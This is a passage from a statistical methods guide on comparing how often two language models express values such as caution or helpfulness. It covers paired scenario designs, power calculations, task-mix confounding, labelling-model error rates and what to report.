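The table applies this to 500 scenarios, with *D* = 0.02 and a within-scenario variance of 0.064 for each model. The unpaired column assumes that each model answers a different set of 500 scenarios, and uses the between-scenario variance of 0.096 from the previous section. All figures are in percentage points, and the last column is 2.80 times the paired standard error.

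| Repeats | Standard error, unpaired | Standard error, paired | Smallest difference detected with 80% power, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.53 | 1.72 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 2.09 | 0.95 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 2.02 | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| Unlimited | 1.96 | 0.63 | 1.8 |

Repeats can reduce the variance of a paired comparison much more than the variance of one model's frequency. For a single model, unlimited repeats could reduce the variance by a factor of only 1.67, because most of it lay between scenarios. Pairing removes most of the variance between scenarios and leaves the variation between answers, which repeats do reduce. Unlimited repeats could therefore reduce the variance of the paired comparison by a factor of 1 + 0.128/0.02, or 7.4.

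Comparing two models also changes the best way to divide a budget between scenarios and repeats. If each scenario costs $2 and each answer costs 2 cents, the best number of repeats per scenario rises from eight for estimating one model's frequency to about 18 per model for estimating the difference between two models.

This advantage depends on how similar the models are. A *D* of 0.02 means their chances of expressing the value correlate at about 0.90 across scenarios. If the correlation were 0.5, *D* would be 0.096, and ten repeats would reduce the standard error only from 2.12 to 1.48 points. A pilot should therefore include both models.

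Evidence from tests with correct answers suggests that models often agree closely. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variation between repeated answers to the same question usually exceeds the variation between questions that remains after pairing. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, two typical models have to differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison with one answer each to be significant. Either pairing or averaging over repeats lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang's rule of thumb for paired tests with one answer per question is that the variance of the difference is about *p*(1 − *p*). For a frequency of 20%, that is 0.16, close to the 0.148 in the example. It is an open question whether models agree as much about values as about programming problems.

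Miller turns the formula around to plan a study:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*D* + *W*₁/*k* + *W*₂/*k*)/δ²

To detect a two-point difference in the example, a study needs about 2,900 shared scenarios with one answer each, or 640 with ten answers each. The unpaired comparison needed 6,500 conversations per model.

The researcher subtracts one model's frequency from the other's in each scenario, then divides the standard deviation of these differences by √*n* to get the standard error of their mean. This doesn't require estimates of *D* or *W*. If several scenarios come from one template, the standard error needs to be clustered by template.

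When each model gives a single answer per scenario, only the scenarios where they disagree help show which model is more cautious. Suppose both models show caution or both omit it in 426 of 500 scenarios, only the first shows it in 47, and only the second does in 27. The first model's rate of caution is then higher by 20/500, or 4 percentage points. If the models were equally cautious, each of the 74 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 47 to 27 would occur about 3% of the time.

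Pairing works only if everything else is the same for both models, including the wording, the simulated user, the labelling model and the timing. GPT-4o's answers to the trolley problem changed within nine days, so a team that tests one model this week and the other next week may mistake a change in the service for a difference between models. Alternating requests between the two models avoids this.

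### Unlike users and tasks

Real conversations can't be paired in this way, because people choose which model to use and what to ask it. Huang and colleagues compared Claude 3 Opus with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in conversations from the same week. The label "helpfulness" appeared in 10.5% of 9,218 subjective conversations with Opus and 22.3% of 301,753 with 3.7 Sonnet. The 11.8-point difference is about 36 standard errors, so sampling error can't explain it.

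But people used the two models for different things. The subjectivity filter kept 62.1% of Opus conversations and 43.1% of those with 3.7 Sonnet. The most common task for Opus was writing academic papers (17.2%), followed by creative writing (15.3%). Huang and colleagues therefore also compared the models within two kinds of task. In software development, "helpfulness" was 17.5% for Opus and 8.5% for 3.7 Sonnet, although overall it was higher for 3.7 Sonnet.

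The mix of tasks alone can reverse the overall order of two models. In this invented example, model A expresses a value more often than model B in both tasks, but less often overall.

| | Software | Writing | Share of software | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 10% | 20% | 14% |
| Model B | 25% | 5% | 80% | 21% |

The researcher can remove the effect of the task mix by weighting tasks the same way for both models. If software and writing each count for half, the frequencies are 20% for A and 15% for B. If the gap between the models varies by task, the result depends on the weights, which should match the task mix in the population the claim is about.

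The 2025 figures appear to show such a reversal, probably because the overall and task percentages have different denominators. The overall percentages are shares of conversations. Huang and colleagues do not state a denominator for the task percentages, which look more like shares of value mentions. In their main sample, "helpfulness" is at 9.0% in software and 3.9% in creative writing. Its share of all value mentions, about 5.9%, lies between those two figures, while its share of conversations, 23.4%, is far above both.

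If the task figures are shares of mentions, even the comparison of 17.5% for Opus with 8.5% for 3.7 Sonnet is unreliable. Suppose Opus's software conversations had two labels on average and 3.7 Sonnet's had four. "Helpfulness" would then appear in 35% of Opus's conversations and 34% of 3.7 Sonnet's. The privacy software could produce such a difference in label counts, because it removes rare labels, and this affects a small sample more. The five most common values in software add up to 59.5% for Opus and 31.4% for 3.7 Sonnet. Huang and colleagues conclude that Opus expresses values at higher rates, but the loss of rare labels would produce the same pattern.

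The number of software conversations is also missing. Software was not among Opus's two most common tasks, so it can account for at most 15.3% of the sample, or about 1,400 conversations. If the percentages were shares of conversations, a 9-point gap would be significant with about 70 Opus conversations. Without the number of conversations and the denominator of the percentages, the software figures can't show which model expresses helpfulness more often. But they do give good reason to doubt that the overall gap of 11.8 points comes from the models alone.

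### Matching and regression

Huang and colleagues' software grouped tasks separately for each model, and they paired groups with similar descriptions by hand. They matched "Assist with software development and technical debugging" for Opus with "Specialized software development and technical implementation assistance" for 3.7 Sonnet. Debugging and building new software may call for different values, so these groups are only roughly alike. They could not match tasks more finely because the privacy software released totals for only one attribute of a conversation at a time.

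Anthropic's 2026 study controlled statistically for task, topic and the values the user expressed. A common way to do this is regression, in which the researcher estimates how much each task, topic and user value raises or lowers the outcome, then compares the models on the variation that remains. This method can handle many characteristics at once, but it has four weaknesses.

Researchers can't adjust for anything they did not record. Even within the same task and topic, users of one model may write longer messages, know more about their subject or face higher stakes than users of the other.

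Controlling for the characteristics of conversations only partly corrects for differences in the mix if those characteristics are recorded with errors. Suppose two models behave identically, showing a value in 30% of software conversations and 10% of writing conversations. Software makes up 20% of one model's conversations and 80% of the other's, and the rest are writing. The raw frequencies are then 14% and 26%, a gap of 12 points that is entirely due to the mix. If the labelling model assigns the wrong task in one conversation in ten, a gap of 5.6 points remains within each labelled task, so the control removes only about half of the difference.

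Controlling for users' values can also hide part of the difference between two models, because a model can influence the values its users express. A cautious model, for example, may lead users to talk about safety later in the conversation. Controlling only for the values in the user's first message would avoid this.

Finally, a regression needs conversations of each kind with both models. If hardly anyone asks one of the models legal questions, the comparison on legal questions depends on the regression's assumptions rather than on data.

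The same difficulties affect comparisons between languages. *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (2026), a study of values in debates written by people and by models, compares Chinese and English but does not treat the comparison as main evidence, because the topics and the make-up of the data also differ between the languages.

A company can avoid these problems by assigning users to models at random, which balances both recorded and unrecorded user characteristics. Outsiders can get a similar benefit by running each model on the same simulated scenarios, though the results apply to those scenarios and not to real traffic.

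### Labelling errors that differ between models

A labelling model may make more mistakes on one model's replies than on the other's, for instance by labelling a habit of adding "it depends" as caution. Suppose two models both express caution in 20% of conversations. The labelling model has a sensitivity of 0.85 for both, but a specificity of 0.95 for the first and 0.93 for the second. The observed frequencies will be 21.0% and 22.6%. The table shows what happens to this false difference of 1.6 percentage points as the sample grows.

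| Conversations per model | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | −2.0 to 5.2 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 to 2.7 points |
| 100,000 | 1.2 to 2.0 points |

The study would probably find no statistically significant difference between two equally cautious models with 1,000 conversations, but with 100,000 it would find a difference of more than eight standard errors.

Correcting both models' frequencies with the same error rates widens the false gap between them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends correcting a labelling model's figures with its sensitivity and specificity, estimated from human labels. If the researcher estimates these rates on the first model's responses and uses them for both models, the correction divides the false gap by 0.80, increasing it from 1.6 to 2.0 points.

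Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied this mistake with models that judged whether answers to exam questions were correct. He measured a judge's quality by *J*, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose labels are unrelated to the truth. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.38 when it judged Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.09 when it judged Gemma 3 12B. A correction with shared error rates then put the wrong model ahead, with an interval that excluded zero. On mathematics questions, the *J* values were 0.52 and 0.40, and the interval for their difference included zero.

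Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each tested model, along with the difference between them. Two models can have the same *J* but different error rates, so this check can miss a problem. For example, if the true frequency is 20%, a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95 give an observed frequency of 21%, while a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85 give 31%, even though *J* is 0.80 in both cases. Researchers should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately across models.

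Labelling models may also be biased towards models from their own family. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes this family bias as overconfidence in those models' answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the conversations in Anthropic's 2026 study and was also one of the three models compared. All three were Claude models, so a bias towards Claude in general would largely cancel out, but a bias towards Sonnet 4.6's own style would not. Because the study used an equal mix of languages, a labelling model that marked warmth too readily in Hindi would inflate all three models' figures alike, unless the error also depended on which model was being labelled.

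Three checks can reveal errors that differ between models:

- **A second labelling model.** It should come from another company and label the same conversations. If the gap between the tested models changes much, it depends on who does the labelling. If the gap stays the same, the two labelling models may still share an error.
- **Hidden identity.** The researcher removes model names and standard phrases from the conversations before labelling. Huang and colleagues did not name Claude in their prompt for extracting values, but they note that it is often recognisable. To find out how well the disguise works, the researcher can ask the labelling model to guess which model wrote each reply.
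- **Error rates for each tested model.** People who do not know which model wrote a reply label a random sample from each one.

The last check is the most informative but needs the most human labelling. Detecting the difference between specificities of 0.95 and 0.93 with 80% power would take about 2,800 human-labelled conversations per model. Researchers can instead apply prediction-powered inference to each model separately, which corrects both frequencies without assuming equal error rates. In the example, 400 human labels per model would give an interval of about 4 points either side of the estimated difference, however many conversations the labelling model labels, so the study couldn't support a claim about a two-point difference.

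### Detectable and large

With enough data, almost any two models will show a statistically significant difference on almost any value. Anthropic's 2026 study sampled about 103,000 conversations per model and placed each conversation on four axes. On the axis from deference to caution, Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.14σ towards deference and Opus 4.7 averaged 0.24σ towards caution, a gap of 0.38σ, where σ is the standard deviation across all conversations.

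If the conversations are independent, each average has a standard error of 1/√103,000, or about 0.003σ, and the standard error of the difference is 0.0044σ. The gap is therefore about 86 standard errors. Even a design effect of 4 would leave it at 43. Sampling error doesn't explain the difference between these two models on the axis, but labelling errors and incomplete controls still could.

For an individual conversation, the difference is modest. If positions on the axis are normally distributed with standard deviation σ for each model, the difference between two randomly chosen conversations, one from each model, has a standard deviation of σ√2. The chance that the Opus 4.7 conversation is more cautious is the share of a normal curve below 0.38/√2 = 0.27, which is about 61%, compared with 50% if the models did not differ. Anthropic also describes the differences as small relative to the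 variation across conversations.

The 61% may apply only to similar requests, because The Decoder's account implies that Anthropic removed the effects of task, topic and user values before it measured the variation. If the two conversations were drawn from ordinary traffic, differences in what people ask would add variation and bring the figure closer to 50%.

A small shift in the average can still matter at the extremes. Under the same normal model, 1.6% of Sonnet 4.6 conversations and 3.9% of Opus 4.7 conversations lie more than 2σ towards caution. Someone worried about excessive warnings would encounter such conversations more than twice as often with Opus 4.7. This ratio depends heavily on the shape of the distribution, so researchers should count the extreme conversations directly.

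Whether a difference is large enough to matter depends on its consequences, which the number of standard errors doesn't measure. If one model's rate of cautious replies is two percentage points higher than another's, it gives one more cautious reply in every 50. That may be trivial for film recommendations but important for questions about medication. Before collecting data, researchers should decide on the smallest difference that would matter, because they can make almost any result sound important afterwards.

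The same threshold helps when a study finds no significant difference. A measured difference of 0.5 points with a standard error of 0.81 has a 95% interval from −1.1 to 2.1. If only differences of three points or more matter, the researcher can conclude that the models are similar enough. With a standard error of 3 points, the interval would run from −5.4 to 6.4, so the researcher could not rule out a difference that matters in either direction.

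Some researchers try to interpret a comparison between two models by calculating the power their study had to detect the difference they observed. This adds no information because the p-value already determines that power. For example, a p-value of exactly 0.05 always corresponds to a power of about 50%. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses the observed difference only to calculate how many test items the next study would need to detect a difference of that size.

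### A decision procedure

1. Write down the population the claim covers, the main values and the smallest difference that would matter.
2. Give both models the same scenarios if the claim allows it. Otherwise assign users at random, or record the task, topic, language and first message of every conversation.
3. Run a pilot with both models, and choose the number of scenarios and repeats so that 2.80 standard errors is no more than the smallest difference that matters. For several main values, use the larger multiple that the correction requires.
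4. Alternate requests between the models over several days, and hide their identities from the labelling model.
5. Calculate the difference and its interval, with observations grouped by scenario, template or user, and correct for the number of tests.
6. Estimate the labelling model's error rates for each tested model, and recalculate the difference with them.
7. Recalculate the difference for each wording, simulated user and labelling model. If it changes sign by more than chance would explain, limit the claim to the conditions in which it holds.
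8. Compare the whole interval with the smallest difference that matters, as in the table below, which uses a threshold of three points.

| Interval for the difference | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 3.5 to 6.0 points | The models differ by an amount that matters |
| 0.5 to 2.0 points | The models differ, but by too little to matter |
| 1.0 to 5.0 points | The models differ, and the difference may or may not matter |
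| −1.0 to 2.0 points | The models are similar enough for this purpose |
| −2.0 to 5.0 points | The study is inconclusive |

### What to report

- both frequencies, with the counts and the denominator
- the difference and its interval, and whether the comparison was paired
- for a paired comparison, the correlation between the models' results across scenarios, as Miller recommends; with it, readers can calculate the paired standard error from the two models' separate standard errors
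- the numbers of scenarios, repeats, wordings and users
- how many values and pairs of models the researchers tested, and how they corrected for this
- for real conversations, each model's mix of tasks and languages, and the difference before and after adjustment
- the labelling model, the number of human labels, and the sensitivity and specificity for each tested model
- the size of the difference in terms a reader can picture, such as one more cautious reply in 50
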